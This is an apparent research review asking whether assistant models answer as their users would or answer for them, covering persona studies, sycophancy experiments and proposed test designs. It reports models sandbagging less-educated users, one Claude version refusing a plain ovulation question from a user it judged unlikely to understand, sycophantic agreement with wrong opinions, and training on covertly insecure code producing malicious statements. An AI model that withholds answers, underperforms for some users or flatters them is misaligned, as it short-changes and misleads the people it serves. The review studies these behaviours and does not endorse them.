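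The other differences come from exploratory analyses without that correction. People in the memory group shared more pieces of personal information as the days went on, although they didn't describe their conversations as more intimate than the others did. After the first session, people with either personalised chatbot were less willing to act on its advice, by 0.34 to 0.39 points out of seven. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that seems to know too much too soon may put people off. But on the first day the memory chatbot had nothing to remember and, as they acknowledge, differed from the control only in its instructions, so the instructions may have caused the drop in both groups.

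The researchers planned the experiment to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed smaller ones. It also tested only information that people had knowingly provided. The researchers told the chatbots not to speculate beyond that information, so the results don't show how people are affected when a chatbot guesses their age or class from their writing and adapts to the guess.

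### Adjusting to an audience

The shifts that Zhong and colleagues found look more like adjustments to an audience than imitations of the user. Suspicion is the clearest example, because it is an attitude towards the person asking, and Claude can't have become more suspicious of Bender by answering as Bender would. The more frequent reasoning could also be extra care with an expert reader.

Claude's lower confidence also fits this explanation, since someone describing how they would behave might well be more cautious in front of a person who studies their behaviour. The researchers asked Claude 21 follow-up questions about the dilemmas, including how comfortable it had been answering and whether it would change its mind under pressure. Its answers shifted significantly on 15 of them, generally towards hesitation and self-doubt.

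Claude mostly gave the same pattern of answers for prominent AI figures as for the general population, at a slightly lower level. If it were adopting these figures' views, its answers on particular cases should also have shifted relative to others in the same task. Only 13 of 100 dilemmas and 4 of 99 exam questions ranked significantly higher or lower for prominent AI figures than for the general population. Grading changed more, with 28 of 100 quoted exchanges moving up or down the ranking.

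Shifts in confidence and grades are still weaker evidence than shifts in suspicion, because an alignment researcher might also doubt a model's account of its own behaviour and grade its work harshly. A model imitating such a researcher could therefore produce both shifts. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to know how Askell would have graded the same exchanges.

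## Does the model answer as such a user would, or for such a user?

The mixture of authors describes a model that answers as its user. A model that answers for its user follows a different formula. Let x be the conversation so far, y a possible reply and u a type of user. Then

p(y | x) = Σᵤ p(u | x) · p(y | assistant, u, x)

This differs from the mixture of authors only in the last factor, which is now the probability that an assistant would give reply y to user u, rather than the probability that u would write y.

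Suppose the wording of the "rotten cold" message makes it 80% likely that the writer believes antibiotics cure colds. Suppose also that people who believe this would recommend antibiotics 90% of the time, and other people 10% of the time. A model answering as the user then recommends antibiotics with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If different wording lowered the 80% to 20%, this probability would fall to 0.26.

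Now suppose that an assistant never recommends antibiotics for a cold, but explains why they don't work to 90% of the users who believe in them and to 20% of the others. A model answering for the user gives this explanation with probability 0.76 after the first wording and 0.34 after the second. Its answers change about as much as those of the model answering as the user, so an experimenter who measured only the size of the change couldn't tell the two apart, even though the model answering as the user gets the medicine wrong. A test of resemblance therefore needs questions that the user and a good assistant would answer differently.

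Even a wrong answer doesn't settle the matter, because a sycophantic assistant would also repeat the user's beliefs.

### The Assistant as a character

In the persona selection model, Marks and colleagues treat the Assistant as something like a character in a story that the language model writes. They think we can sensibly discuss this character's beliefs and preferences, as we would those of someone in a novel, even if we shouldn't attribute any to the network itself. The character is partly human. When asked why people crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". So an assistant model that sounds like a person isn't necessarily imitating the user.

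On this account, each training example is evidence about what sort of character would give that reply to that message. Researchers have found that training a model to put security holes in code when given ordinary requests leads it to say, in unrelated conversations, that it wants to harm people. Marks and colleagues explain this result by saying that someone who secretly sabotages code is more likely to be malicious. The effect doesn't appear if the requests openly ask for insecure code, because writing it is then just following instructions.

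The same reasoning suggests that a user's message should mostly be evidence about the user. A misspelt question about colds makes it more likely that the user knows little medicine, but it is weak evidence about the character who will reply. The persona selection model therefore suggests that the language model will answer for such a user rather than as one, at least while it stays in the Assistant persona.

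The model doesn't always stay in the Assistant character. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the formatting that marks a chat message, it continued the text as if the request were part of a computer file instead of writing a poem. They also cite Lu and colleagues, who found that emotional conversations can move a model's activations away from the Assistant region, after which the model behaves less like an assistant. A user could therefore influence which character answers, but that character needn't resemble the user.

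Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant's traits fully explain what an assistant model does. The possibilities range from a network that has goals of its own and only plays the Assistant to a neutral simulator in which only the characters have goals. In between, post-training might create a simple mechanism that chooses which character speaks. In their example, Alice knows about events up to 2025, and Bob's knowledge ends in 2020. Developers who train the model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics might get an Alice who lies, or a model that switches to Bob for that subject. A similar mechanism could in principle give users with little education a less knowledgeable character. Those users would get worse answers, but not the ones they would have given themselves.

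### Buggy code

An early result from programming looks like a model answering as the user would. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI had trained further on public code, and used test cases to check whether the Python programs it wrote worked. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) recounts that Codex wrote worse code when the prompt contained subtle bugs, and that the gap in quality between buggy and clean prompts grew with the size of the model. *Inverse Scaling* attributes this to imitation. In the training data, code with bugs is probably followed by more code with bugs, so a better predictor will add more of them.

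We would expect this growing gap if larger models were better at recognising a careless programmer, but it could also grow just because larger models write more correct programs to begin with. Suppose bugs in the prompt reduced every model's share of correct programs by a fifth. A small model would fall from 10% to 8%, a gap of 2 points, and a large one from 50% to 40%, a gap of 10 points, even though both were equally sensitive to bugs.

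A model could also fail because it doesn't detect the bug. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) tested four other models on partial programs with a small change that would cause an error unless the rest of the program worked around it. On one set of problems, the models completed 41 to 55% of the unaltered programs correctly but only 0.5 to 3% of the altered ones. With no partial program, they did better than with the altered ones, solving 4 to 9% of the problems. The researchers suspect that the models missed the change or reproduced patterns common in their training data.

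A single small change is weak evidence that a programmer is incompetent, so an inference about the programmer can't easily explain a fall from about half to almost nothing. A better explanation is that the model overlooked the change. In that case it would write an ending that suited the original program, whereas a model imitating a careless programmer would make new mistakes. Overlooked bugs are a less natural explanation for the Codex result, since larger models should notice more bugs, and imitation remains a reasonable explanation there.

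The mixture-of-authors account, if correct, applies directly to Codex, which was continuing somebody's file with no second speaker. An assistant model responds as a second speaker, so it may fix the bugs in a beginner's script instead of imitating them. Marks and colleagues make the related point that base models can write good code but often don't, because good code isn't always the most probable continuation, and that post-training draws the ability out.

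### Users with little education

Perez and colleagues (2022) reported that models sandbagged, giving less accurate answers to users who seemed less educated. They put a biography of a "very educated" or "very uneducated" user before questions from TruthfulQA. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) point out that this test didn't use publicly available models and had no results for questions without a biography. Without that baseline, it couldn't show whether the "very uneducated" user got worse answers than normal or the "very educated" user got better ones.

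Poole-Dayan and colleagues filled these gaps with GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, all of which are now old. They used multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and 1,000 multiple-choice science exam questions from SciQ. The users described in the biographies included Dr. Sharon Williams, a neuroscientist with a Harvard doctorate; Jimmy, from a small town in Texas, who fixes old cars and "didn't get much schoolin'"; and Alexei, who comes from a Russian village and writes broken English. On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for the less educated users than without a biography.

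Jimmy and Dr. Williams differ in much more than education, so the researchers also tested pairs of biographies with very similar wording and the same hobbies, where only the education differed. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and questions | No biography | US, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, more educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
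| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 66.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 45.7 | 48.4 | 50.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

With matched biographies, GPT-4's accuracy barely changed. Llama's science scores fell sharply with any biography, and Llama did worse for the educated American than for the uneducated one, so education can't be the main cause. Only Claude consistently did worse for less educated users, and the largest drop by far was for the Iranian user.

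A drop in accuracy could mean that Claude answered as that user would, since someone with little schooling would get many science questions wrong. But it could also come from refusals to choose an option, which the researchers counted as failures to answer correctly. Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. It told one user that the question seemed to be outside the experience of someone from a small village. When Alexei asked on what day of the cycle ovulation usually occurs, it suggested talking about fishing or old cars instead. In both refusals, Claude was responding to the user as an assistant, though it misjudged what the user needed.

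In other replies, Claude answered as the user, taking on his background and ignorance as well as his way of speaking. Asked about the amniotic egg, it wrote "I reckon I ain't never heard of no amniotic eggs" and added that its schooling had concentrated on reading, writing and arithmetic. Asked about investing, it said that people in its village didn't worry about such complicated money matters.

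The same model could also imitate a user's broken English while giving a correct answer. When asked about a type of diagram, it replied "A bar graph, Alexei" and explained how bar graphs differ from pie charts. It copied Alexei's way of speaking, but it addressed him by name and so was answering him as someone else.

The biographies may have encouraged this, since few people begin an exam question by describing their hobbies and home town, and a model could take such an introduction as an invitation to role-play. Some of the replies begin with a stage direction, such as "speaks in simple, broken English". If Claude was treating the biography as a persona prompt, its replies don't show how it would have answered a user whose education it had to guess. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up is unusual and that their generated biographies are caricatures.

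Another test found no effect. In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (June 2024) gave six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, 750 hand-checked reasoning questions preceded by a biography of an educated or uneducated user. Average accuracy fell by about 1% with either biography, and answers to the uneducated user were 0.1% more accurate than answers to the educated user. With 4,500 answers per biography, an average difference of more than about two percentage points would probably have been significant.

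This is good evidence against a general habit of answering as the user, because someone with little education would surely do worse on maths and science questions. It is weaker evidence about popular misconceptions, since none of the questions came from TruthfulQA. Personas of any kind may also have little effect on these questions. When Vaugrante and colleagues told the models to answer as experts, accuracy rose by only 1%, which wasn't significant either.

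Both tests used models that developers have since replaced. The alprazolam case and the shifts towards named AI researchers involve newer Claude models and look more like caution than imitation. But neither varied the user's education, so they can't show whether newer models still give worse answers to users who seem less educated.

### Agreement, register and difficulty

Post-training might also explain some of these errors. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that raters without much expertise tend to prefer answers that confirm what they already believe. A model trained on such ratings would repeat uninformed users' misconceptions because people like them had rewarded it for doing so.

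This is a form of sycophancy, and some forms are easy to distinguish from answering as the user. Poole-Dayan and colleagues cite earlier findings that models repeat users' political views (Sharma and colleagues, 2023) and wrongly admit to mistakes when users question them. A model that apologises for a correct answer after the user objects is plainly responding to the user, because a person like the user wouldn't apologise for having disagreed with the user.

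When a model instead repeats a political opinion that the user has just expressed, the two explanations predict the same answer. But Alexei's question about ovulation contained no opinion for Claude to agree with, so flattery can't explain why Claude failed to answer it. A tendency to withhold information from people who seem unlikely to understand it can explain the failure. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that post-training may have taught Claude to withhold information from such users to avoid misinforming them.

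A model can also match the user's register (vocabulary and level of formality) without adopting their beliefs. Someone who asks a short question in plain words will often get a short, plain answer, as Alexei did about the bar graph. Sometimes the content should change too. A good answer to a ten-year-old's question about black holes leaves out the equations because the audience is a child, though this also makes the answer more like what a ten-year-old would say.

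Register, tailoring and subject matter all make replies resemble prompts. Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, reported in January 2026 that the sophistication of prompts and the sophistication of replies were correlated. Subject matter could explain this, because difficult questions need sophisticated language in both the prompt and the reply. The correlation therefore does not by itself show that cleverer users get better answers, as some people thought in 2023 about ChatGPT. A precise question about the tax treatment of employee share options, for example, needs technical terms, and so does its answer.

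To see how strong this effect could be, let D be the difficulty of the question, and suppose that

prompt sophistication = D + e

reply sophistication = D + f

where e is everything else that affects the prompt, including the user's style, and f is everything else that affects the reply. Suppose also that D, e and f are independent, so that the user's style has no influence on the reply at all. If D has a variance of 1 and e and f each have a variance of 0.25, the correlation between prompts and replies is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. Among questions of equal difficulty, it would be zero.

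Averaging over large groups, such as all the users in a country, could strengthen the correlation further, because it removes most of e and f but leaves any difference between countries in how difficult their users' questions are. A high correlation could therefore occur even if users' style had no effect on the model's answers.

### Writing the user's turn

If an assistant model usually spoke as its user, we might expect it to be good at writing the user's side of the conversation. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle tested this with 11 open assistant models in *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026). Each model answered a question, then the researchers added the marker that opens a user's turn and let the model continue. Another model judged whether the result was a genuine follow-up, meaning it reacted to something specific in the conversation.

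When the models wrote the user's next turn, it usually wasn't a genuine follow-up. They often repeated the original question, kept explaining as the Assistant or produced planning notes. The eight Qwen3.5 models solved between 42 and 97% of a set of school maths problems, yet five of them never produced a genuine follow-up to those problems when they always chose the most probable next token. On one chemistry question, two Qwen models both answered correctly. The smaller one then wrote a user's turn that questioned the reaction conditions, while the larger one copied the question.

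The models had some ability to write as the user. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes less probable tokens more likely to appear, raised the largest Qwen model's rate on an instruction-following test to 43.7%, and the 27-billion-parameter model's rate on the maths problems from zero to 22%. The models also did better when the conversation gave the user something obvious to say. After the researchers ended a poem with "What do you think?", another model, GLM-4.7, wrote as the user that the poem was great but shorter than requested.

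These rates probably understate how well the models can imitate a user. The maths problems came from a benchmark, where nobody follows up on an answer, and the judge counted a new question as a failure, though many real users would ask one. The test is still some evidence against the popular account, because an assistant model that slips into writing as its user should do so easily when the user's turn comes, and these models mostly kept to the original task.

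Marks and colleagues found that the Assistant's preferences also appear when the model writes the user's turn. They wrote a user message that promised Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. One was a task it likes, calculating a probability with dice, and the other was one it dislikes, working out how to poison a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the result of the flip. Claude continued it with the side that led to the dice task 88% of the time and the other side 1% of the time. The effect held across 50 versions of the message. The base model typically gave each side about 50%.

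Marks and colleagues suggest several explanations, including that post-training strengthens the Assistant's traits in everything the model writes. Whichever is right, the user's words took on the Assistant's preferences, which is the reverse of the influence described in the popular account.

Researchers who use language models to simulate users call this problem assistant bias. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for its source in the model's activations. They had Qwen 3.5 9B reflect twice on each of 720 real conversations, once from the user's point of view and once from the assistant's. They averaged the activations at the first token of each kind of reflection and subtracted the assistant average from the user average. Because both reflections concern the same conversation, most of the effect of its topic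 should cancel out.

Steering the model along the resulting direction changed how it wrote. Given the goal of assembling flat-pack furniture, the model normally wrote a long, formal request for help. When the researchers steered it towards the user, it wrote two short sentences. When they steered it towards the assistant, it wrote an elaborate set of instructions. Another model rated how closely the requests resembled real users' messages, on a scale from 1 to 5. Steering towards the user at the most effective layers raised the average from 1.5 to almost 3.8, while steering towards the assistant lowered it to just over 1.

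The direction also pointed modestly away from most of 20 traits typical of an assistant, especially being accommodating, rational and cooperative. So the model represents speaking as a user and speaking as an assistant differently, as the formula with a separate Assistant requires. But the reflections came from an assistant model instructed to take each point of view, so the direction may partly represent the model's stereotype of a user.

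Further results support that suspicion. Steering made the model more willing to give up on an unhelpful conversation, raising the share of conversations it abandoned from 48% to 67%. But the model didn't get better at predicting when the real users had stopped, and at the strongest setting it often gave up in the first few turns. In simulated maths tutoring, steering brought the writing style closer to that of real students. It also exaggerated, by an average of 17.9 percentage points, the behaviours the model had been told to display, and sometimes obscured the differences between individual students. A model can therefore become more like users in general without becoming more like a particular user, as the popular account requires it to.

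### Do the answers match real people?

Surveys record what real people say, so they can be used to test claim 4, resemblance. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used persona prompts to have small open models answer as members of particular groups, then compared the results with American opinion surveys. Resemblance should be easier when the prompt tells the model which group to answer as than when the model has to guess from spelling and topic.

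Model versions that responded more strongly to a persona usually imitated the group less accurately. In eight comparisons between versions of the same model, the more responsive version had always been post-trained, and in six it fitted the human answers worse. The largest drop in fit, for Qwen2.5, was 1.41 nats (natural-log units), which means the model gave people's actual answers about a quarter as much probability on average (e⁻¹·⁴¹ ≈ 0.24).

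Much of the problem was exaggeration. Suppose 55% of older people and 45% of younger people agree with a statement, but the model gives 95% and 5%. The model correctly predicts that older people agree more, but greatly overstates the difference. Dividing its log odds by about 15 would correct both figures. Zhou and colleagues made this kind of correction using a single number for each version, chosen using human answers. After the correction, picking the more responsive version made predictions worse by at most 0.005 nats.

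The correction can't help when the model has the groups in the wrong order. On another set of survey questions, the models got the direction of the difference between groups right only 57 to 70% of the time, and guessing would get 50%. Two halves of the human respondents agreed on the direction 95% of the time, so random variation among the people can't explain most of the models' errors. Even after correction, the models closed only 12 to 29% of the gap between guessing 50/50 and matching the human answers.

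The models tested had 7 to 9 billion parameters and chose between fixed options, and larger models may capture differences between groups more accurately. But a model that often gets a group's opinions backwards when told to answer as a member is unlikely to reproduce them by accident when the prompt only hints that the user is a member. If such a hint changes the model's answers a lot, the change could reflect an exaggerated or inaccurate picture of the group.

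Real users also reveal many traits at once. When Zhou and colleagues added or changed one trait in a person's full profile, the effect on base models was only 2 to 10% as large as when the trait stood alone. They warn that such small effects are sensitive to rounding in the calculations. But the result suggests that experiments that isolate one attribute, as most on stated identity do, could greatly overstate how much that attribute matters in a long conversation.

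Cho and Cheong (2026), in *Personality Latents*, tried to reproduce individuals instead of groups. For each person in their training data, they learned a list of 128 numbers from the person's posts. A small network converted the list into 24 vectors, which they placed in front of the prompt to an assistant model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted the numbers and the small network until the model gave the person's posts a high probability. They also trained an encoder to estimate the numbers for a new person, and could then refine the estimate on that person's posts.

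Cho and Cheong tested the method by asking the model personal questions, such as what it does in its first ten minutes at a party full of strangers. A separate classifier, trained only on human writing, inferred personality from the answers. The table shows how well its inferences matched the personality types that 120 people had reported on a forum. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| What the model received | Questions about everyday situations | Interview questions |
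|---|---|---|
| The person's numbers, refined | 0.754 | 0.782 |
| The encoder's estimate of the numbers | 0.649 | 0.729 |
| Five of the person's posts | 0.592 | 0.656 |
| Another person's numbers | 0.499 | 0.468 |
| Nothing | 0.528 | 0.556 |

The refined numbers clearly carried something about the person into the answers, since another person's numbers didn't work, but exactly what is less certain. Cho and Cheong acknowledge that the classifier may respond partly to topic or vocabulary, and people who display a personality type on a forum may also write about that type. Every method gave weak results on two other collections of writing, which came with scores on the five traits that psychologists more often use.

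The five-post row is the closest to ordinary chat, because the model saw the person's writing without being trained on it. Its scores are only modestly higher than those of a model given no information about the person. That model's 0.556 must be chance, so a difference of a few hundredths means little. Still, the model scored slightly higher with the posts on both sets of questions and in all three collections, which suggests that a model can pick up a little of someone's personality from a few samples of their writing.

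Even that doesn't show that a chatbot answers as its user. The model has to speak as a person to answer a question about how it behaves at parties, but it can answer a question about a rash as the Assistant. The refined numbers are even further from ordinary use, because Cho and Cheong chose them to make the model write like that person. Their result shows that an assistant model can take on an individual's traits when researchers optimise its input to produce them, but not that it does so whenever that individual asks for help.

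## How could the account be tested?

A direct test would show a model ordinary writing by a real person, ask the model a question, and compare its answer with those of people who write similarly. Most experiments that used writing style as the cue had no data on how the writers themselves would have answered. Experiments that used opinion surveys told the model which group to answer as.

A model's answer might change with the writing of the prompt for at least four reasons. The model might be answering as the user would, tailoring its answer to the user, agreeing with an opinion the user has expressed, or copying the user's style without changing what it says. Several of these can happen at once, so the aim is to measure how much each contributes.

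### What each explanation predicts

Researchers could collect multiple-choice questions that people often get wrong and whose right answer doesn't depend on who is asking. They would put each question to a model in a plain style and in another style, and record which option it chooses. They would also let it answer freely, and measure the vocabulary, level of detail and warnings in its answers. The table shows what each explanation predicts for this test and four variations on it.

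| Test | Answering as the user | Answering for the user | Sycophancy | Copying style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the question in another style with the same meaning | Choices move towards those of people who write that way, mistakes included | Detail, explanation and warnings change, but the facts don't | No change | Wording changes, but choices don't |
| Attribute the styled text to a third person | Effect mostly disappears | Effect mostly disappears | Agreement weakens but may remain | Copying continues |
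| Replace the assistant model with its base model | Effect grows | Effect shrinks | Effect shrinks, if training on ratings caused it | Copying continues or grows |
| Let the user state no opinion | Effect remains | Effect remains | Effect disappears | Copying continues |
| Ablate the internal user direction | Effect shrinks | Effect shrinks | Agreement with stated opinions mostly remains | Copying mostly continues |

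In the third-person test, a user with a plain writing style passes on a stranger's question and wants the answer for their own use. If the user planned to forward the answer to the stranger, a good assistant would still adapt it to the stranger.

Researchers can attribute an opinion to a third person in the same way. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) compares a belief that the user states in the first person with the same belief attributed to a professor, and predicts less sycophancy towards the professor's. *SWAY* (2026) cites more recent experiments in which first-person framing increased sycophancy. But an opinion attributed to someone else can still sway a model. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) tested 14 open models on more than 42,000 factual questions, with no suggested answer, a right one or a wrong one, and phrased the suggestions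 in 21 ways. Attributing a wrong answer to an unnamed expert lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points, more than all but one of the other phrasings. The third person in the test should therefore have no special authority.

The phrasing "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" lowered accuracy the most, by 29 points. It asks the model to speak for a group that includes the user, which is close to asking it to answer as the user. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that this wording may turn the task into continuing a scenario, so it can't cleanly measure sycophancy.

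Their results also show why counting changed answers isn't enough. On average across topics, a wrong suggestion turned 19.5% of right answers into wrong ones. But 4.5% of right answers became wrong even when the user suggested the right answer, and those changes can't be agreement with the user. They can't be random variation either, because the models always chose their most probable next token. Adding almost any sentence to a prompt probably changes some answers, so researchers should compare the effect of an opinion with that of an irrelevant sentence of similar length.

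The user's style may also affect how readily a model agrees. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model agreed with opinions in prompts that sounded like a casual message from a friend, but agreement fell to 5% with neutral framing and 2% with expert framing. A model might therefore adopt a wrong opinion more often from a casual question than from a formal one, and researchers could mistake this agreement for answering as a casual writer would. To distinguish the two, researchers need to ask each question in both styles with no opinion, with a right opinion and with a wrong opinion.

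Removing the opinion doesn't fully rule out flattery, because a model could guess the user's beliefs from their writing and repeat them to please the user. Researchers could tell the model, in both styles, that an examiner will read the answer and the user will never see it. A model that flatters the user should then repeat those beliefs less, while a model that answers as the user should still make the user's mistakes.

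The base-model test needs a document with only one author, because in a chat even a base model would write the assistant's reply. The researchers could give the base model a page on which someone describes their weekend and then fills in a quiz. The assistant model would receive the same description and quiz question in a user's message. If the base model makes the mistakes the writer would make and the assistant doesn't, post-training has probably stopped the model from answering as the user.

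For the ablation test, researchers should learn the user direction from natural writing, since probes trained on stated identities often fail on ordinary conversations. They should also ablate random directions as a control and check the model's accuracy on plain questions. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, steering a model against sycophancy reduced its agreement with hard but true statements from 100% to 70% under neutral framing. Ablation can't distinguish answering as the user from answering for the user, because both depend on the model's representation of the user.

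### Comparing the model with real people

To test claim 4, resemblance, researchers could ask several thousand adults to write a short message on a set subject, such as a complaint about a late parcel, and then take a quiz without looking anything up. They would group the writers by style before seeing the quiz answers. They wouldn't use age, race or education to form the groups, because the account is about people who write alike, who may differ in all three.

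The model would then receive one person's message, help with the complaint, and answer a quiz question. The question's wording would be the same for every message, so its meaning and difficulty couldn't differ between groups. The messages would also have the same subject, since everyone had complained about a parcel.

This comparison works only on questions that the groups answer differently. If the groups agree, even a model that answers exactly as its user would will give them all the same answer. The researchers can use one set of people to find suitable questions, but they should measure the differences again in new people, because the largest differences in the first set are partly due to chance.

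*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) gave models information about a group and measured how well their answers matched the group's survey answers. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) also measured how closely models' answers matched a group's, and included prompts with no information about the group for comparison.

How closely a model's answers match a group's is a poor test of whether the model answers as its user, because it can come close to any group just by knowing how people in general answer the question. Robbani found that the best predictor of a group's answers was the average of other groups' answers to the same question. For groups defined by age and political party, this average was off by 0.133, compared with 0.211 for a probe of the model's activations and 0.300 for the model's own answers (zero is a perfect match). Robbani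 also ranked the groups on each question by their predicted opinions. The model's rankings had a correlation of only 0.06 to 0.11 with the real ones, although the human data were reliable enough for a correlation of 0.81 to 0.86.

The researchers should therefore test whether the difference between the model's answers to two groups matches the difference between the groups' own answers. The invented example below shows why the researchers need the groups' own answers.

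| | Right answer | Wrong answer X | Wrong answer Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who write in style A | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| People who write in style B | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Either model, after style A | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Model 1, after style B | 86% | 1% | 13% |
| Model 2, after style B | 86% | 13% | 1% |

Both models lose 4 points of accuracy when the style changes, and their answers change by the same total amount, so they look alike on these two measures. But Model 1 moves towards the mistake that people who write in style B tend to make, as the popular account predicts, while Model 2 moves towards the mistake they tend to avoid.

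A single number can summarise this over many questions:

β = Σ (m_B − m_A)(h_B − h_A) / Σ (h_B − h_A)²

h is the share of a group who choose an option, m is the probability that the model chooses it after reading that group's writing, and the sums cover every option of every question. In the example, β is 0.4 for Model 1 and −0.2 for Model 2. If a model reproduces the whole difference between the groups, β is 1. If its changes are unrelated to the groups' answers, β is close to 0. A value above 1 means that the model exaggerates the difference, as Zhou and colleagues found with persona prompts.

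β can be positive even if the model has inferred nothing about the user. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) reports that when the smallest model chose a wrong option, it chose the students' most common wrong option 51.6% of the time. For the largest model, the figure was 59.3%. Guessing among three wrong options would give 33%, and the prompts contained no cue to the user. Suppose that an unfamiliar style only makes a model less accurate, and that people who write in that style know less about the subject. The model and those people will both choose the most common wrong option more often, so β will be positive.

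One remedy is to use questions on which the groups make different mistakes, as in the example. Another is to include some subjects that one group knows better and some that the other does. Suppose the first group knows more about engines and the second more about wine. If the model answers as its user would, it should do better on engines after reading the first group's writing and better on wine after reading the second's. If it is instead confused by an unusual style, or gives careless answers to people who seem uneducated, it should do worse on both subjects. The questions must be hard enough that the model has room to improve.

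The model might also reproduce a stereotype of the group instead of the group's real answers. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024) compares models with members of a group and with outsiders imitating them. On questions about race, outsiders exaggerated how difficult it is to belong to the group, and the models exaggerated it even more. To check for this, researchers could ask each group to guess how the other would answer. If the model's changes match these guesses better than they match the real answers, the model is giving the answers that other people expect from the user.

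Finally, the researchers should explicitly ask the model to answer as the writer of the message would. If β is close to zero even then, the model can't imitate such writers. A β near zero in ordinary conversation would then show only this inability, and a better model might still imitate its users.

### How many questions would it take?

Suppose a model answers 80% of plainly written questions correctly, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point fall when the style changes, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if the style has no effect. The figures below are calculated from these assumptions.

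If the model answers the same questions in both styles, the number of questions needed is

n = (1.96 √d + 0.84 √(d − δ²))² / δ²

where δ is the fall in accuracy, 0.03, and d is the share of questions that it gets right in only one of the two styles. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. If d is 10%, the model gets 6.5% of questions right only in the plain style and 3.5% right only in the other. The formula then gives about 870 questions.

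If the researchers use different questions for each style, each style needs

n = (1.96 √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / δ²

where p₁ is 0.80, p₂ is 0.77 and p is their average. This comes to about 2,900 questions per style. Pairing therefore reduces the total number of answers from about 5,900 to 1,740.

The number of questions needed depends on d, the share of pairs that disagree, which the researchers should estimate in a pilot. If 20% of pairs disagree, they need about 1,740 questions, and if 5% disagree, about 430. If the answers in the two styles were unrelated, about 34% of pairs would disagree and pairing would not reduce the number of questions needed.

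Some disagreement comes from random variation between answers to the same prompt. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a more general formula that includes this:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / δ²

Here ω² is how much the true difference between the two styles varies from question to question, σ_A² and σ_B² measure the random variation in the answers to each style, and K is the number of times the model answers each prompt. In Miller's example with 198 questions, increasing K from 1 to 10 reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. He advises against lowering the model's temperature to reduce the randomness, because this changes the behaviour under test and can increase the differences between questions.

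The comparison with real people needs its own calculation. For each question, let the human difference be how much more often people in group B choose their favourite mistake than people in group A do, and let the model's difference be the same quantity for the model. Suppose the human difference has a standard deviation of 10 points across questions, and that everything unrelated to it adds a standard deviation of 30 points to the model's. To detect a given β with the same error rates then takes about

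n = (1.96 + 0.84)² (30/10)² / β²

questions, or 440 for a β of 0.4 and 1,760 for a β of 0.2.

The human answers would probably cost far more than the model's. If 300 people from each group answered each of the 440 questions, the researchers would need 264,000 answers, or 6,600 people answering 40 questions each. Even then, each measured difference between the groups would have a standard error of about 4 points. Unless the researchers corrected for this noise, they would estimate a true β of 0.40 as about 0.34 on average.

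### When a rewrite changes the question

Researchers who rewrite questions in another style have to check that the questions still mean the same thing. In *PersonaFactory*, Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) had language models rewrite real and synthetic chat messages in the styles of invented users without changing the request. Another model compared each rewrite with the original under a strict standard. It classified 74.0% of rewrites as making exactly the same request, 18.5% as adding content, 4.1% as leaving content out and 3.5% as changing the scope. One rewrite put a request for a poem about the cosmos in the style of a Vietnamese factory worker, but added a comparison with a phone-repair video and dropped the instruction to explore our place in the universe.

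If 26% of quiz rewrites also changed the request, and the model's accuracy on those fell by 12 points, its average accuracy would fall by about 3 points. That drop would be as large as the effect in the sample-size calculation, even though style had no effect. A lenient check wouldn't catch the problem, since the one Doan and colleagues used passed 91.5% of the rewrites that the strict one flagged.

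People also rated, on a five-point scale, how well a rewrite preserved the meaning and how well it matched the intended style without caricature. The average ratings were 3.94 for meaning and 3.63 for style, but 15.7% of the ratings for meaning were 1 or 2. These results are preliminary and come from 11 submissions covering nine languages. A test of persona conditioning should have at least two people check every pair of questions and should discard a pair if any of them thinks the two versions differ in meaning. Other people should then answer the questions, each seeing only one version of a question, to check that the styled version isn't harder.

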